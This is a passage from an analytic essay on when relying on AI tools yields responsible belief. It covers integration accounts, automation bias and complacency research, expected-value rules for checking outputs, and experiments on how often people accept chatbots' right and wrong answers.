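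The condition applies to Saira's use of EarSpeak, not to the device itself. Her use can fail to meet it even if the device is closely involved in her thinking. Naeem and Hauser follow J. Adam Carter and Jesper Kallestrup, who distinguish integration that makes a device part of a person's cognition from integration that makes her beliefs responsible. The iCart shopper might have the first kind without the second. Wheeler's remedy would prevent both kinds by keeping people aware of the device, whereas Naeem and Hauser want people to achieve the second.

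In a 2010 paper, Pritchard suggested that a process could become integrated more passively, just by producing true beliefs over a long period, provided that the person would become aware if any of those beliefs turned out to be problematic. Naeem and Hauser set passive integration aside because it doesn't make the user sensitive to the reliability of the process, and they note that Pritchard endorses the active kind in later writings. A thousand correct summaries might bring the credulous clerk close to passive integration, but they wouldn't enable him to notice when the tool began to fail.

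Naeem and Hauser describe two routes to active integration. On the reflective route, Saira studies how EarSpeak works, reads about its updates and learns in which conditions it works well, so she knows what a malfunction would look like. Users of AI can often follow this route only partway, because even the engineers who train a neural network may not know why it succeeds. But users can still consult experts or check a track record. The rule-following clerk took this route when she compared summaries with contracts for a month.

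The non-reflective route requires long and varied use of the device but no theory of it. The user forms many beliefs with the device, which combine with her other beliefs and lead to new ones. Eventually she develops a sense of when the process is working properly, which can make her stop even during fluent use. This is again counterfactual sensitivity, but to the reliability of her own process rather than to a speaker's honesty. The alert clerk seems to have taken this route. Naeem and Hauser admit that it usually takes longer, and until the user develops this sense, she relies on the tool without the protection that the sense provides.

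Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, calls scientists' reliance on AI applications "blind" because the applications are opaque. On Naeem and Hauser's account, reliance on an opaque system need not be blind in Ryle's sense. People cannot inspect the workings of their own memory either, but they often notice when it fails them. Being alert to an AI application's failures does not answer Koskinen's other objection, which is that scientists can trust the colleagues they depend on because those colleagues can take responsibility for what they do, and an AI application cannot.

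### Errors that give no sign

A user can notice a failure only if something about it conflicts with what she knows or expects. Naeem and Hauser imagine a cardiologist whose surgical AI recommends cutting an important vein. She knows from her training that surgeons must handle this vein with great care, so she suspects the AI is wrong. Epistemologists call this kind of reason to think a claim is false a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater, such as a flickering display on a calculator, is a reason to distrust the source.

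In another of Naeem and Hauser's examples, Faiza asks a chatbot where deep-sea creatures get their energy. She is no expert, but she knows the deep sea is dark, so she would reject the answer that the creatures live directly on sunlight. If the chatbot wrongly answered that they eat certain rocks, she would have no reason to object. Naeem and Hauser concede that such rough knowledge is rarely enough for integration, and that the general public will find it hard to integrate systems that answer questions about everything.

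The condition applies to ways of using a tool, so Faiza might meet it when she asks the chatbot about cooking, which she knows well, but not when she asks about marine biology. The chatbot answers both kinds of question in the same style, and she may read the answers with the same ease. She may therefore be unable to tell, just from using it, on which topics she would miss its errors.

If EarSpeak fails at random because of fluctuations in some internal component, Saira may still notice when it misses her kitchen table, but she cannot learn, as Amna did, to avoid the situations in which it fails. She can only decide whether to keep using it, and an error rate that is acceptable for finding a chair may be too high for crossing a road.

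The most serious difficulty for Naeem and Hauser is an error that is as plausible as the truth. Small alterations to a stop sign can make a computer vision system read it as a right-of-way sign. A user approaching a junction is about as likely to meet one sign as the other, so neither reading would surprise her. Naeem and Hauser reply that a process can be reliable without being infallible, so responsible users needn't catch every rare error. If somebody altered many signs, the process would become unreliable, but expecting the user to notice would be unreasonable. They think society should protect her instead, as it already protects human drivers by prohibiting tampering with signs.

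This is a good reason not to blame the user. A driver who crosses a junction because vandals have removed the stop sign isn't careless, but that doesn't show that she assessed whether the sign was there. The clerk who accepts a plausible fee from the wrong contract is in a similar position, except that no law or custom keeps summaries accurate, so he lacks the protection drivers have unless the firm or the tool's developer tests the summaries.

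Forming a belief responsibly also differs from being responsible for how one acts on it. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who outsource work to AI are no less responsible for mistakes in the final product, although they may sometimes share that responsibility with the AI's designers. A clerk who accepts a plausible but wrong fee may have used the tool sensibly and still be responsible for the entry.

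Naeem and Hauser also concede something to Wheeler by recommending that an AI system prone to many subtle errors stay noticeable during use. The remaining disagreement is smaller than it first appears. Naeem and Hauser accept a tool going unnoticed until it fails, whereas Wheeler wants the user to be aware of it before she has any reason to suspect a failure. Their approach works well when a failure startles the user, but if it doesn't, she has to be looking already to catch it, and even then she may need to compare the output with something else.

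### A tool that changes without notice

A developer can replace the model behind a tool without telling its users. The nearest case in Naeem and Hauser is that of Saira, whose reliable device develops a new fault. An update could change more, because it might remove old errors and introduce new ones without changing the output's style.

Saira reads about EarSpeak's updates, so an announcement would make her more cautious. Without one, she can notice a problem only from the outputs. The rule-following clerk is less able to notice a problem, because she enters the summaries of standard forms without reading them.

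The alert clerk has a better chance of noticing that the AI has become less reliable. Suppose she enters 250 summaries a week, one in 100 is wrong, and she recognises one error in five. She then catches an error about once every two weeks. If an update raises the error rate to one in 20, she will catch two or three a week. If she treated two or more catches in a week as a warning, the chance of a warning would be about 71 per cent in the first week after the update, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 9 per cent in any ordinary week. She would still miss about ten wrong summaries in that first week. If she recognised only one error in 50, she would catch one every four weeks even after the update, and would probably not realise that anything had changed.

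This calculation assumes that she keeps count. She can tell from an absurd fee that one summary is wrong, but she can detect a fall in reliability only over many summaries. If she notices each oddity and then forgets it, she might correct every error she recognises without realising that errors have become more frequent. Integration requires her to be in a position to realise this, so a feeling that something is off may not be enough unless she also remembers how often she has had it.

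Updates can also make a tool better. If a new version of EarSpeak announced every closed door, its silence would tell Amna that there was no closed door ahead, but she would not find this out because she has learned to ignore its silences. A user who responds only to failures can go on distrusting a tool long after the reason is gone. Amna would keep using her cane to check for doors when she no longer needed to, which is much less serious than walking into one.

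### What being in a position to notice requires

The phrase "in a position to notice" could set a very low standard. Even the credulous clerk would presumably notice if the tool produced a blank page. It could also mean that the user would notice every failure, but nobody meets that standard even when relying on her own eyesight. Naeem and Hauser reject the second reading, since they don't expect people to become aware of every subtle way a process can go wrong. They don't specify which failures a user must be able to notice, or how many.

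A reasonable standard would be that the user would notice a fall in reliability large enough to matter for her purposes before it did unacceptable harm. Whether she meets this standard depends on the kinds of error the tool makes, her knowledge and the stakes. Ten wrong entries in a week might be tolerable for stationery orders but not for contracts worth millions. The same clerk, with the same habits, could therefore be using the tool responsibly for the orders but not for the contracts.

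"In a position to" is also ambiguous. In one ordinary sense, the credulous clerk is in a position to notice Wednesday's absurd fee, but he enters it anyway. Naeem and Hauser must mean more, because they say that Saira *would* become aware that something was amiss. That awareness must also affect what she does. If confident wording persuades a clerk to dismiss her doubt, as in Kubsch's example of the bouncing ball, her sensitivity to errors doesn't prevent them. Ryle would also expect the experience to change how she handles later summaries. A clerk who corrects an absurd fee but reads the next summary exactly as before hasn't learned anything about the tool.

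Ryle's account of dispositions suggests that someone who has never encountered a failure can still satisfy the condition. Glass can be brittle even if nothing has ever struck it, because being brittle means that it would shatter if something did. Similarly, a careful driver can be prepared for a runaway donkey without ever having imagined one. Saira could notice that EarSpeak hadn't mentioned her kitchen table even if this were its first mistake, because she already knows where the table is.

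But this works only for failures that conflict with something the user already knows. She can learn that the tool overlooks handwritten amendments only if she encounters such an error or hears about one from someone who has. This is one reason to show people failures during training.

It is also hard to know whether such a user has the disposition. We know that an unbroken pane of glass is brittle because other panes have broken. Ryle says the careful driver's readiness shows in how he converses and handles the controls even when nothing critical is happening. A clerk might show hers by opening a contract now and then, or by slowing down when a summary concerns an unfamiliar kind of agreement. If she does nothing of the sort, her confidence that she would notice a failure is poor evidence that she would. A supervisor could find out by slipping a few wrong summaries into her work. He might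 have to repeat the test, because a person's readiness to notice failures, unlike the brittleness of glass, may fade if none occur for a long time.

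## Complacency, automation bias and how often one should check

Aviation researchers worried about this kind of fading long before chatbots existed. As automated systems became more reliable, the people who monitored them saw fewer failures, and in 1981 Earl Wiener suggested that they might become complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) quotes a NASA definition of complacency as self-satisfaction that may make an operator less vigilant because she assumes without justification that all is well. But self-satisfaction is hard to observe, and people can check too little without feeling satisfied, so it is more useful to define complacency by behaviour, as checking too little given the error rate and the stakes.

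Complacency concerns how often someone checks over a long period, including days when nothing is wrong, whereas automation bias can occur only when something available to the user contradicts the system's cue or lack of one. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) compares two pilots who follow the same automated navigation instruction. The pilot whose instruments visibly contradict the instruction may be showing automation bias, but the pilot who has no contrary evidence is not. The credulous clerk may be complacent on the error-free Tuesday, but he can't show automation bias until something available to him contradicts the tool.

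Some researchers call an operator complacent only if the lack of checking has a visible effect, such as a missed malfunction. This makes complacency easier to measure, but a clerk who accepted AI outputs without checking them wouldn't count as complacent if the outputs happened to be correct.

### Errors of omission and commission

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who did much of the early work on automation bias, distinguished errors of commission from errors of omission. A user makes an error of commission when she acts on an incorrect cue despite other information that contradicts it. She makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the system has not prompted her, despite other information showing that she should. For example, a pilot might not correct a drift in altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter disagrees with the flight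 plan. In the purchasing office, entering a wrong notice period is an error of commission, and failing to warn a manager about a penalty clause because the summary doesn't mention it is an error of omission.

In 1992 Mosier and colleagues staged an engine fire in a flight simulator. An automated checklist advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, but other cockpit indicators contradicted this advice. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75 per cent of the pilots followed it, while 25 per cent of pilots with a traditional paper checklist made the same error. The comparison suggests that about a third of the errors with the automated checklist would have happened anyway. It doesn't show why the rest happened. The pilots may not have looked at the indicators, or they may have looked and trusted the checklist more.

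The best-known early experiment on missed failures is by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993). Bagheri and Jamieson describe the flight simulation it used, in which participants did three tasks at once. They kept an aircraft inside a rectangle with a joystick, controlled eight pumps to keep the fuel in two tanks between 2,000 and 3,000 gallons, and monitored software that normally corrected abnormal readings on four engine gauges. When the software failed to correct a reading, participants had ten seconds to do it themselves. For some participants the software corrected a constant 87.5 per cent of malfunctions, for others a constant 56.25 per cent, and for the rest it switched between these rates every ten minutes. Participants with the constant, highly reliable software were poor at detecting its failures, which the researchers took as a sign of complacency.

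Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the experiment with an eye tracker. Again, the participants with software whose reliability was constant and high detected the fewest failures, and they looked at the gauges significantly less than the others. Nobody told participants when they had missed a failure, so those who seldom looked had little chance of finding out that they should look more.

### A shortcut or too much trust

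Mosier and another psychologist, Linda Skitka, attribute automation bias to a mental shortcut. People generally try to save mental effort, and following a cue is easier than collecting and comparing information. Users can take this shortcut without thinking that computers have special authority. In a 2000 study, Skitka and colleagues found only a fairly weak correlation between believing that computers make better decisions and making errors of commission.

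Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), instead trace both complacency and automation bias to excessive trust. They think operators may respond to this trust consciously or unconsciously. People tend to expect a lot of machines. When Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked participants to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would do a task, most expected the aid to do much better. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes made participants trust it more, even though the researchers had told them it had made twice as many errors as they themselves had.

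The two explanations may fit different situations. In earlier work by Skitka and colleagues, all the relevant information was easy to see, and belief in the superiority of computers strongly predicted whether people followed recommendations that contradicted that information. Skitka and colleagues think attention and effort matter more when the information is harder to get. A clerk who has to find the contract in another database may not bother. If she has the contract open beside the summary and enters the summary's figure anyway, she probably trusts the tool too much.

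Researchers first studied these problems in people who had several things to do at once. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. But a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in single tasks too, such as looking for cancer in radiological images, so a clerk who does nothing but enter summaries may also be prone to it. Experience doesn't reliably prevent these problems either. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues, by contrast, found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

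### Evidence not consulted and evidence overridden

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias. A user shows weak bias when she follows a cue without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, and strong bias when she follows it despite knowing of such evidence. Weak bias is therefore a failure of monitoring. The credulous clerk shows weak bias if he doesn't open a contract that would have exposed a wrong notice period, at least if he could reasonably have been expected to open it. He shows strong bias if he hesitates at Wednesday's absurd fee and then decides that the tool must be right.

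If a clerk's reading slows for a fraction of a second at a contradiction, but she isn't aware of the slowing or the contradiction, she fits neither definition well, because her mind has still registered it.

Jovchevski and colleagues think that weak bias can amount to negligence when much is at stake. Strong bias involves what they call epistemic deference, treating another's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. They think deference may be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people on a task that people can't verify, but they object to it when the user has seen evidence from which she could tell that the system is wrong.

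Their example of weak bias is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs with a simulated electronic system. In the simpler scenarios, incorrect advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3 per cent and commission errors by 65.8 per cent, compared with working without advice. This was partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistakes.

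Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate strong bias with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without help from an AI. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own independent estimate. This improved the estimate in 29 cases and made it worse in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 cases, about 7 per cent of the AI-assisted estimates, as automation bias. Time pressure did not make such cases more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

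This way of counting is questionable because it makes the outcome of a case the test of whether an expert trusted the AI too much, and even sensible deference sometimes leads to a wrong answer. The clerk whose best policy is to follow a 95-per-cent-accurate tool whenever they disagree still gives up a correct answer in about 17 per cent of the disagreements, and it would be odd to call those cases bias. The pathologists' changes did harm more often than good, which might mean they had a bad policy for using the AI, but a split of 38 to 29 could easily be due to chance.

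Jovchevski and colleagues discuss the related objection that experiments like this one do not control for the experts' confidence. Someone who is unsure of her own estimate may be rational to defer to a system that has worked well for her. They reply with the case of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy. An AI scoring system labels her high-risk, and the officer follows it because it is generally accurate, even though he knows that its data include too few people with incomes like hers. His lack of confidence doesn't excuse him, because he had a specific reason to trust the system less in this case. That seems right, though he would have made the same mistake even if the applicant had later defaulted.

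A game in Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence that strong bias exists. Players judged from a stranger's record whether he would cooperate, received advice, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the stranger very probably would not cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated without advice, but 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Uncertainty is a less plausible explanation here than it was for the pathologists, because these players had already reached a clear judgment. The game does not show how often people override their own judgment like this at work.

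### The need for a benchmark

Suppose the alert clerk enters a plausible fee that the tool copied from the wrong contract. The right contract was a few clicks away and would have shown the mistake, so she seems to have shown weak bias. But the same is true of anyone who leaves some summaries unchecked and happens to miss an error like this. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count evidence that the user could reach only with unreasonable effort. To apply this limit, one has to know how much checking is reasonable.

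The human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed signal does not prove that an operator was complacent. An operator with several displays can't look at all of them at once, so she will miss some signals even if she divides her attention in the best possible way. To show that she was complacent, one must show that she looked less often than she should have, which requires a benchmark for how often to look. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacent" unfairly blames the operator. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes them as writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

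In a chapter of *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply a benchmark for the flight simulation. They assumed that a participant can look at only one task at a time, and at most once per second. Never looking at a task carries a penalty of 1, looking at it constantly carries a penalty of 0, and the best strategy has the lowest total penalty over the three tasks. By this benchmark, participants with constant, highly reliable software used a worse strategy than the others. But their strategy improved over time, which Bagheri and Jamieson consider inconsistent with complacency. One would not expect this improvement if growing trust had made them careless, but they could still have been checking too little throughout.

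Surprisingly, the model also implies that participants should look at the gauges equally often however reliable the software is. This is largely because the penalty depends on the percentage of failures missed. Software that corrects 87.5 per cent of malfunctions leaves one in eight for the participant, and software that corrects 56.25 per cent leaves three and a half times as many, but the penalty for missing all of them is the same. If each missed failure did equal harm, it would make sense to look less often at the more reliable software, and some of the behaviour that the model penalises might be right. Bagheri and Jamieson had a reason to use percentages, since they told participants that the three tasks were equally important. In an office, though, the number of errors usually matters.

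People can also check too much, which Moray calls sceptical monitoring. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) documented a related tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid or override its advice even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgment.

### When a check pays

Expected value theory can provide a benchmark for the clerks. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses it to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The calculation accounts for how likely a failure is, how often each would miss one or raise a false alarm, and the losses from wrong decisions and gains from right ones. A clerk can use a simpler version to decide whether to open a contract.

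Let *p* be the probability that a summary is wrong, *d* the share of errors that a check catches, *L* the loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of the check. If the clerk doesn't check, the expected loss is *pL*. If she does, it is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, because the check takes time and some errors still get through. The check therefore pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose that an uncaught error wastes 200 minutes of the firm's time, and that opening the contract to check the tool's summary takes 3 minutes. If the tool is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a check that catches every error saves 4 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. A check that catches only 70 per cent of errors saves 2.8 minutes, so the clerk would do better to enter the summary without checking.

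For a check that takes 3 minutes, the table shows how high the error rate must be before the check pays.

| Loss from an uncaught error | Check catches every error | Check catches 70% of errors | Check catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 15% | 21.4% | 75% |
| 200 minutes | 1.5% | 2.1% | 7.5% |
| 2,000 minutes | 0.15% | 0.21% | 0.75% |

Even a fairly unreliable tool may not be worth checking for a small stationery order. But if a mistake in a contract would waste most of a working week, an error rate of one in 600 summaries is enough to justify a check that catches every error.

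The rule leaves out false alarms. If a check also leads the clerk to question one sound summary in 20, and each of these takes 25 minutes to sort out, the average check takes about 1.2 minutes longer. At an error rate of 2 per cent, even a check that catches every error then no longer saves time overall. The rule also uses averages, which suits a firm that enters thousands of summaries but not one that a single loss could ruin.

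The alert clerk's automatic check takes almost no time, so it can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors. If she recognises one error in five, she saves the firm an average of 0.8 minutes per summary at an error rate of 2 per cent. The automatic check also makes deliberate checks less valuable, because it leaves fewer errors to catch. About 1.6 per cent of the summaries that seem fine to her are wrong, and opening the contracts for all the summaries that seem fine is still just worthwhile if it exposes every remaining error. If she recognised three errors in ten, the figure would fall to about 1.4 per cent, and opening those contracts would no longer be worth the time. She could then enter nearly all summaries without thinking about them and still be checking as much as she should. The credulous clerk would be complacent if he did the same, because nothing reduces the 2 per cent error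 rate for him.

It also matters that the clerk spends the 3 minutes while the firm loses the 200. A clerk who has to enter 50 summaries an hour may therefore check too little even without trusting the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable for predicting people's behaviour but preferred to use them because it reduced their own professional risk. Training such users to be more sceptical would do little good, since they already doubt the tools.

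Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. They discuss Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used during the Gaza war to list potential targets. Analysts reportedly approved some targets after only a few seconds, which others have called automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that, insofar as the analysts did not have time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system. Under the rule, a check could have been well worth making even if the analyst had no time to make it.

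### Error rates for different tasks

A single error rate for a whole tool can lead a clerk to check the wrong things. In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 summaries were wrong, and 40 of the errors were in the 100 summaries of contracts with handwritten amendments. The error rate was therefore 40 per cent for amended contracts and about 1.1 per cent for standard forms. If each error let through again loses 200 minutes, and a 3-minute check catches every error, checking a standard form takes more time than it saves on average. A clerk who knew only the overall rate of 5 per cent would have reason to open all the contracts, which would take 3,000 minutes. The rule-following clerk spends 300 minutes opening the amended contracts and loses 2,000 minutes to the ten errors she lets through. Her total is 2,300 minutes, compared with 10,000 for the credulous clerk, who lets all 50 errors through.

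An average can also make a tool look safer than it is. If a better version made a fifth as many errors in the same proportions, its overall error rate would be 1 per cent, and no check would seem worthwhile. Yet 8 per cent of its summaries of amended contracts would still be wrong. The loan officer made this kind of mistake when he relied on the scoring system's general accuracy to judge an applicant of a type that was rare in its data.

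Error rates differ in this way because a tool may read typed text well and handwriting badly, or may have learned from many examples of one kind of case and few of another. A user can sometimes guess which cases are difficult, but she has to check to find out how much worse the tool does on them.

### Learning the error rate

A clerk who enters AI summaries without reading them cannot learn how often they are wrong. Some mistakes will surface without a check, but a wrong notice period may go unnoticed for years. It can therefore be sensible to check a summary even when the errors she might catch in it wouldn't justify the time, because the result helps her decide how to treat hundreds of later summaries.

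People easily take the absence of trouble as evidence of safety. Aerossurance describes how a team of railway workers near Doncaster had a near miss in 2015. They had earlier walked back from their work site without incident while trains were running, and assumed they could do so again after lunch. Even if one such walk in 20 ended in a near miss, the first would have had a 95 per cent chance of being uneventful.

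If *n* checks in a row find no errors, and each would have caught any error, the clerk can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. In the example with a loss of 200 minutes, a check that catches everything takes more time than it saves on average when the error rate is below 1.5 per cent. To be confident that the rate is that low, she has to open about 200 contracts and find nothing wrong. This takes ten hours, which is reasonable if she handles 250 summaries of that type a week. Someone who asks a chatbot about a different subject every day will never make 200 checks on any of them, and has to rely on other people's tests or on a rough guess.

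The clerk should choose the contracts at random. If she opened only those whose summaries looked odd, she would learn how often her suspicions were justified, but nothing about errors that look plausible. After the first 200, she could continue with ten random checks a week, which take half an hour. Suppose the error rate is 1 per cent and an unannounced update raises it to 5 per cent. The chance that she finds at least one error in the next four weeks is about 87 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if nothing had changed. A single error would not prove that the tool had become worse, but it would be a good reason to open more contracts.

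## What experiments show about accepting chatbot answers

A clerk can learn from random checks how often the tool is wrong, but not whether she would have noticed the errors herself. To find that out, someone who knows which summaries are wrong has to compare how often she accepts the wrong ones and the right ones. Her decisions are responding to the summaries' quality if she accepts 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, but not if she accepts 95 per cent of both.

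Someone who accepts a tool's right answers more often than its wrong ones may still not be assessing them. A person who works out a sum on paper and ignores the calculator will agree with it when both are right and disagree when only she is right. She seems to accept right answers and reject wrong ones, although she never considered what the calculator displayed. So an experimenter also has to know what people would have answered alone. If they accept right answers more often than wrong ones, only the part of that difference that their own answers don't explain is evidence of assessment.

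### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments that come close to this design and reported them in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a preprint posted in January 2026. Together with a small additional online sample, the experiments cover 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, where a trial is one person's answer to one question.

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems each suggest a tempting wrong answer. In the original test's best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, could consult it as much as they liked or not at all. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, at random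 for each question, with a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 per cent on average, compared with 65 per cent for people working alone. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than the others.

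The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The third had 450 participants, some of whom earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer and were told immediately whether they had been right. In both experiments, everyone could use the chatbot on every question except one, which served as a baseline.

The follow rates give a figure for sensitivity, the measure used earlier for lie detection. If *H* is the share of right answers that people follow and *F* the share of wrong ones, then

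*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. For the first experiment this gives 1.45 − 0.83, or about 0.6. The table applies the same calculation to every group that had the chatbot.

| Group | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Correct without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | 45.8% |
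| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | 46.9% |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | 32.6% |
| Experiment 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | 42.4% |
| Experiment 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | 64.2% |

The figure of 0.6 is the highest of the three for people working under ordinary conditions. In their own analysis of the third experiment's unpaid group, Shaw and Nave found no reliable difference between how often people overrode right and wrong answers. The apparent effect of the time limit on selectivity could be due to chance, so the negative value under time pressure doesn't mean that hurried people preferred wrong answers.

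Payment and feedback had a much clearer effect. Participants followed more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, so they had not simply become suspicious of everything it wrote.

### What a sensitivity of 0.6 can show

A sensitivity of 0.6 is about three times that of people judging whether strangers are lying, but it made little difference to what these participants accepted because they overrode so few answers. Knowing that they followed an answer raises the odds that it was right by a factor of only 92.7/79.8, or about 1.16, which is almost the same as the figure for lie detection. If right and wrong answers had been equally common, about 73 per cent of the answers they overrode would have been wrong.

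The positive value shows that following depended on something connected with correctness, but not necessarily on an assessment of the chatbot's answers. For example, 13 of every 100 people who consulted the chatbot might have already solved the problem and kept their own answer whatever it wrote. The other 87 might have paid no attention to quality and followed about 92 per cent of its answers. Of every 100 people, about 80 would then follow the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, and the 13 would agree with it only when it was right. The totals would be 93 when it was right and 80 when it was wrong, as in the experiment. Since people working alone solved 46 per cent of the problems, 13 per cent is not implausible.

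The same applies to the effect of payment and feedback. The two follow rates in that group differed by about 35 percentage points, but its participants also solved 64 per cent of the baseline questions without help. They may have judged the chatbot's answers more carefully or done more of the problems themselves.

Shaw and Nave did not record an answer before each consultation, which makes it harder to tell how often the chatbot led people away from a correct one. Participants chose when to open the chatbot, so those who did may have been stuck, or may have wanted to confirm an answer they already had. Access itself was assigned at random, so comparing participants with and without it avoids this problem. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, access lowered the share of correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, or by about 14 answers in every 100. Participants with access consulted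 it on about 53 of those 100 questions. If the chatbot did harm only when people opened it, then in at least 27 per cent of those consultations someone lost a correct answer that she would have reached alone.

So people had access to the knowledge they needed to reject more than a quarter of the wrong answers they asked for. Some may have opened the chatbot instead of starting on the problem, so they didn't necessarily have the right answer and then give it up.

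### Surrender, or a check that found nothing

Shaw and Nave call what they observed "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task, for example to a calculator, but keeps reasoning. They don't think surrender is always irrational, since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy.

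The researchers measured surrender in trials where a participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In 73.2 per cent of these trials, the participant gave the chatbot's answer, which the researchers counted as surrender. In 19.7 per cent, the participant overrode the chatbot and was right, which they counted as offloading. In the remaining 7.1 per cent, the participant overrode it but was still wrong. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 57.9 per cent and offloading rose to 37.1 per cent.

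This method classifies people by the answer they gave, but surrender is defined by how they reached it. A participant who writes "10 cents" may have copied the answer without thinking. She may also have read the chatbot's explanation carefully and found it convincing, in which case she assessed it, though poorly. Or she may have thought of 10 cents first and asked the chatbot only to confirm it. The last case could be common, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Some of the answers counted as surrender may therefore be mistakes that the chatbot did not cause.

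The choice of wrong answers also affects what the experiments can show about unconscious monitoring. The automatic check on content tends to miss plausible falsehoods, and tempting wrong answers are very plausible. A reader who sees "10 cents" may well compare it with her first impression and find that the two agree. In that case she ignored no warning, because the check ran and gave none. The experiments resemble the plausible fee from the wrong contract far more than Wednesday's absurd fee, so they provide little evidence about whether the alert clerk would stop at the absurd one.

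The confidence ratings are the closest thing to evidence about whether participants sensed that an answer was wrong. In the third experiment, participants rated each answer separately, and on average they were as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. If many of them had suppressed doubts, one might expect lower ratings on the questions the chatbot got wrong. But the average also includes people who had confidently overridden the chatbot and people who had never opened it, so it could conceal many who followed the chatbot despite doubts. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since a participant who was ten points more confident had 22 per cent higher odds of being right.

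Payment and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong answers that people overrode, from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent. This suggests that, without them, many participants had not been making a deliberate check they were capable of making. "Surrender" is a fair description of skipping that check, but it goes too far if it means that these people were not evaluating what they read in any way. Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more affected by its errors, while those who enjoyed thinking or scored higher on a reasoning test were less affected. Trust and mental effort both seem to play a part, as they do in the older research on automation bias.

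### When people have already given an answer

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered those again. The advisor was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first experiments. The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could for the answer they assigned, true or false. It was right in all of the first four conversations for some students, in half for others and in none for the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's answer.

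The first conversation gives the clearest sign of assessment, because students did not yet know anything about the advisor's record. It concerned a question that the student had answered with high confidence. In the first two experiments combined, students who disagreed with the advisor came to accept its answer 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong, a sensitivity of about 0.8. Students' prior answers cannot explain this difference, though they might explain the one in Shaw and Nave's experiments, because all of these students had initially disagreed with the advisor. Something about the true answers, or about what the students knew, made the false ones harder to accept.

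That advantage disappeared when students knew little. In the first two experiments, students had felt very unsure about the fifth question, and on it the advisor persuaded them at least as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In the first experiment, it persuaded them 82 per cent of the time with false answers and 76 per cent with true ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One would expect this if people assess content by comparing it with what they know. Jones and colleagues found the advantage in exploratory analyses, not in the tests they had planned, so the finding needs to be replicated.

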